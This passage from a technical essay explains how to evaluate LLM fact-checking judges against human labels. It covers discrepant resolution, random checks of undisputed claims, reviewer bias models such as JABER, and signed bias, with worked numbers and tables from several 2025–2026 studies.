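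The drawback is that the tester may have to give raters a weaker assistant and keep the strongest model for the test. Choosing an assistant from another developer is not enough, because models from different developers share many errors. The tester can measure this overlap by running the assistant and the judges on claims with known answers.

### Comparison samples and planted errors

The tester can measure how much the help changed the labels by having other raters label a random sample of the claims without help, then scoring every judge against both sets of labels. Both sets have to cover the same claims, unlike in the TREC comparison, where the topics differed.

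The tester has to pay to have these claims labeled twice, and a small sample can detect only a large bias. With 200 claims and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The comparison also can't show whether a judge scored higher because raters copied its mistakes or because they corrected their own.

A tester can separate these two causes by planting errors, because the right answers are then known. Someone has to write realistic errors, confirm that they are false, and include enough true claims to identify raters who only become more suspicious, as some of the experts in *DeepFact* may have done.

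How a tester selects the sample can change the result as much as the labelling does. For *Poli-Bias*, two annotators scored 50 pairs of model answers without seeing any judge's output. Half of the pairs were randomly chosen, and half were disagreement cases. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

| | Random half | Disagreement half |
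|---|---|---|
| Claude judge and annotators | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| The two annotators | 0.81 | 0.67 |

These figures are imprecise because each half had only about 25 pairs, and the 95% interval for the 0.69 runs from 0.34 to 0.81. But a tester who looked only at disagreements would have rated the judge much lower.

### Checking claims that nobody disputed

Reviewing only the claims on which a rater and a judge disagree can also make the judge look more accurate than it is, if the tester uses that review to correct the reference labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false. The rater finds 80 of the errors and the judge finds 160, including 64 that the rater also found. Neither flags a true claim as false.

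| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Rater passes | 96 | 824 | 920 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the judge's 160 flags match the rater's labels, so its precision appears to be 40% although every flag is right. The tester then sends the 112 disagreements to a reviewer, who judges them all correctly. The reference set now holds 64 + 96 + 16 = 176 errors, and the judge's measured precision rises to 100%.

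But the judge's recall now appears to be 160 / 176, or 91%, when it is really 160 / 200, or 80%. The other 24 errors are among the 824 claims that both the rater and the judge passed, and nobody has reviewed those.

The missing errors also distort comparisons between judges. A second judge might find 160 errors with no false alarms, but have its disagreements go unreviewed. If its misses are unrelated to those of the rater and the first judge, it will find about 141 of the 176 errors in the reference set, and its other 19 or so correct findings will count as false alarms. Its measured recall will be 80% and its precision 88%, so it will look clearly worse than the first judge even though the two are equally good.

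Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it in 2007. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, reviewing only the disagreements can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much. To get unbiased estimates, researchers must also apply a trustworthy reference standard to at least some of the cases where the two methods agree.

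In the example, the tester could draw 206 of the 824 undisputed claims at random, which is a quarter of them, and mix them with the 112 disputed ones so that the reviewer can't tell which is which. On average, the reviewer will find six errors in the random sample. Each one represents four claims, so the estimates become:

estimated errors = 176 + 6 × (824 / 206) = 200

estimated recall = 160 / 200 = 80%

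The reviewer checks 318 claims instead of 1,000. At six minutes per claim, the pace of the doctors in the study by Jung and colleagues, this takes about 32 hours, including 21 for the random check.

The estimate depends partly on luck because the sample contains so few errors, usually between four and eight. Four errors would give an estimated recall of 83%, and eight would give 77%. It depends on the reviewer's skill too, since a reviewer who overlooked half of the errors in the random sample would produce an estimate of 85%. The tester should also sample some of the 64 claims that both the rater and the judge flagged, in case some of those claims are correct.

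Capture-recapture gives the same total here without any extra checks, since 80 × 160 / 64 = 200. But if the two tended to miss the same errors and had both missed 60, the formula would still give 200, while the random check would find about 15 errors and raise the estimate to 236.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call for more research into whether sampling agreed cases removes enough of the bias in medical studies. For factual claims, the main doubt is whether the reviewer can be trusted, because even general practitioners often disagreed about medical errors.

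A random check also has to include items that never reached the judge. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a model judge to decide whether later papers match ideas that other models predicted. The judge reads only the ten papers most similar to each idea, so its verdicts cannot be used to measure how many matching papers the search missed. Measuring recall would require sampling papers outside those ten and giving human annotators and the judge the same instructions.

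### Three designs that need more testing

In June 2026, Dietz described a prototype in which people decide what information matters. An expert reads answers from several anonymous systems in random order and highlights or notes important information. The expert then marks each piece, called a nugget, as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model helps only after that, by rewording the nugget and searching the answers for it.

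In one example, an expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry. The model turns the expert's note into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime. It also shows matching passages from other answers, so the expert can reword the nugget if it matches too much or too little.

This order protects experts from anchoring on the model's opinion, because they have to form their own first. The procedure takes expert time for every question, although the finished list can be reused for new systems. Dietz reports no user study, so we don't know whether people catch more errors this way. The list of things to avoid is also limited to false statements that someone has noticed, so if no expert questions Guy's Hospital, the list will have no nugget for penalising it.

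The July 2026 paper by Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency that shows reviewers a model's label before they decide. The tool makes reviewers choose a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject", to discourage them from approving the model's label without thinking. It then scores three candidate judges against the reviewers' labels, and only judges with a macro F1 above 0.5 count towards the automatic scores.

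Having to choose a label may slow reviewers down, but they can still copy the label on the screen. The tool's three-week pilot did not test this. It had eight users, about 40 reviewed answers, and no comparison group. Five of the six users who completed a questionnaire said the tool made evaluation more efficient, but that doesn't show the labels were accurate.

The threshold for judges is also low. Suppose reviewers flag a share *p* of the claims, and a judge flags the same share at random. The judge's precision and recall on flagged claims are both about *p*, so its F1 is also about *p*. Its F1 on the other label is about 1 − *p*, and the two average about 0.5. With two labels, a judge that guesses at the reviewers' rate can therefore pass about half the time. Tan and colleagues encourage teams to set a threshold that suits their own application.

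Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, a paper from November, deal with reviewers who share a bias. A project may ask one reviewer after another whether a label is right, and trust the label more each time someone supports it. The paper models the chance of support as:

Pr(support) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = w + d for a correct label and x = −w + d for a wrong one

Here *w* measures how well reviewers tell correct labels from wrong ones, and *d* is the strength of their shared bias towards the label. If *w* is 1 and there is no bias, reviewers support a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If *w* is still 1 but *d* is 2, they also support a wrong label 73% of the time, so more reviews of the same kind cannot distinguish it from a correct label with no bias towards it.

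Suppose the label is equally likely to be right or wrong before any reviews, and 15 of 20 reviews support it. A method that treats the reviews as independent puts the probability that the label is right above 99.9%. JABER also tracks the probability that the reviews share a bias. If that probability starts at 20%, JABER puts the probability that the label is right at only about 80%, which gives the project a reason to seek a different kind of evidence.

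The main real-data test used 40 claims from FEVER, a set of statements checked against Wikipedia. All the reviewers were language models, and some received the same background notes, which could be misleading. One note gave a publication date for *The Hobbit* that was a day late. Two models followed the note, and a third, which searched for its own evidence, restored the correct label.

JABER finished with no wrong labels, but so did several simpler methods. One of them fixed the order of its checks in advance and had exactly the same cost. With different penalties for mistakes and unresolved claims, JABER sometimes had a higher cost than simpler methods.

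Yang and colleagues also analysed model judgments on LLMBar, a dataset of human preferences between answers. On its adversarial questions, follow-up judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% when it was wrong, so they gave almost no information about whether it was correct. None of these tests used human raters who shared an AI assistant.

### Reporting the direction of errors

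Once the reference labels are as fair as possible, a single agreement figure can still hide how a judge fails. A judge that mostly misses errors makes the models it grades look too accurate, while one that mostly raises false alarms makes them look too unreliable. Signed bias measures the balance between these two kinds of mistake:

signed bias = (false alarms − missed errors) / items checked

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 short answers from three small models. Each row of the table covers 300 answers, from Mistral-7B in the first four rows and Llama-3-8B in the last.

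| Labelling method | Kappa | False alarms | Missed errors | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to flag anything the reference answer does not support | 0.021 | 144 | 0 | +48.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, told to flag contradictions and false details | 0.619 | 40 | 17 | +7.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, longer version of the second prompt | 0.455 | 28 | 54 | −8.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same prompt as Gemma | 0.452 | 48 | 34 | +4.7 points |
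| BERTScore, a measure of text similarity | 0.318 | 50 | 51 | −0.3 points |

Gemma and Qwen each made 82 mistakes and had almost the same kappa, but Gemma missed 20 more errors than Qwen. Kappa alone would give a tester no reason to prefer either for catching false statements. Signed bias alone is not enough either, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, as BERTScore's 101 mistakes almost did.

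GPT-5.4's results changed with the prompt because the first version made it reject true details that were missing from a short reference answer, while the human annotator had rejected only contradictions and false details. A large positive bias can therefore mean that the judge and the raters apply different rules. Valjakka and colleagues used one annotator's labels as the reference, and a second annotator agreed well with those labels on a subset of 300 answers (kappa 0.81).

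In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found similar differences among five attribution evaluators, which decide whether a source supports a claim. They compared balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims an evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Another evaluator, Bespoke-7B, had the same balanced accuracy with these two figures nearly reversed.

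On a set of summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while another evaluator with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. When a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. A developer could conclude that a problem was nearly solved or still serious, depending on the evaluator.

The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone. It recommends publishing the full two-by-two table, with separate agreement figures for positive and negative results and their confidence intervals. In the 200-error example, the judge flags 80% of the claims that the rater flagged and passes 90% of those that the rater passed.

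Testers can correct a judge's results once they have measured its bias. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) used a human audit of 200 items to adjust a judge's estimate of how often answers contained invented information, from 33.1% to 34.8%. Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-7B's cut-off score for accepting a claim until the judge's bias was close to zero on outputs from one model. This reduced its average error in estimating other models' error rates on all four datasets they tried, in one case from 14.4 to 3.4 points. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy instead made those estimates worse on all four.

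Such corrections assume that the human labels are right. In the 200-error example, the judge seems to flag too much when compared with the rater's labels, with a signed bias of (96 − 16) / 1,000, or +8 points. Its true bias is −4 points, because it misses 40 errors and raises no false alarms. Adjusting the judge to flag as often as the rater does would remove 80 of its 160 flags, all of them on real errors.
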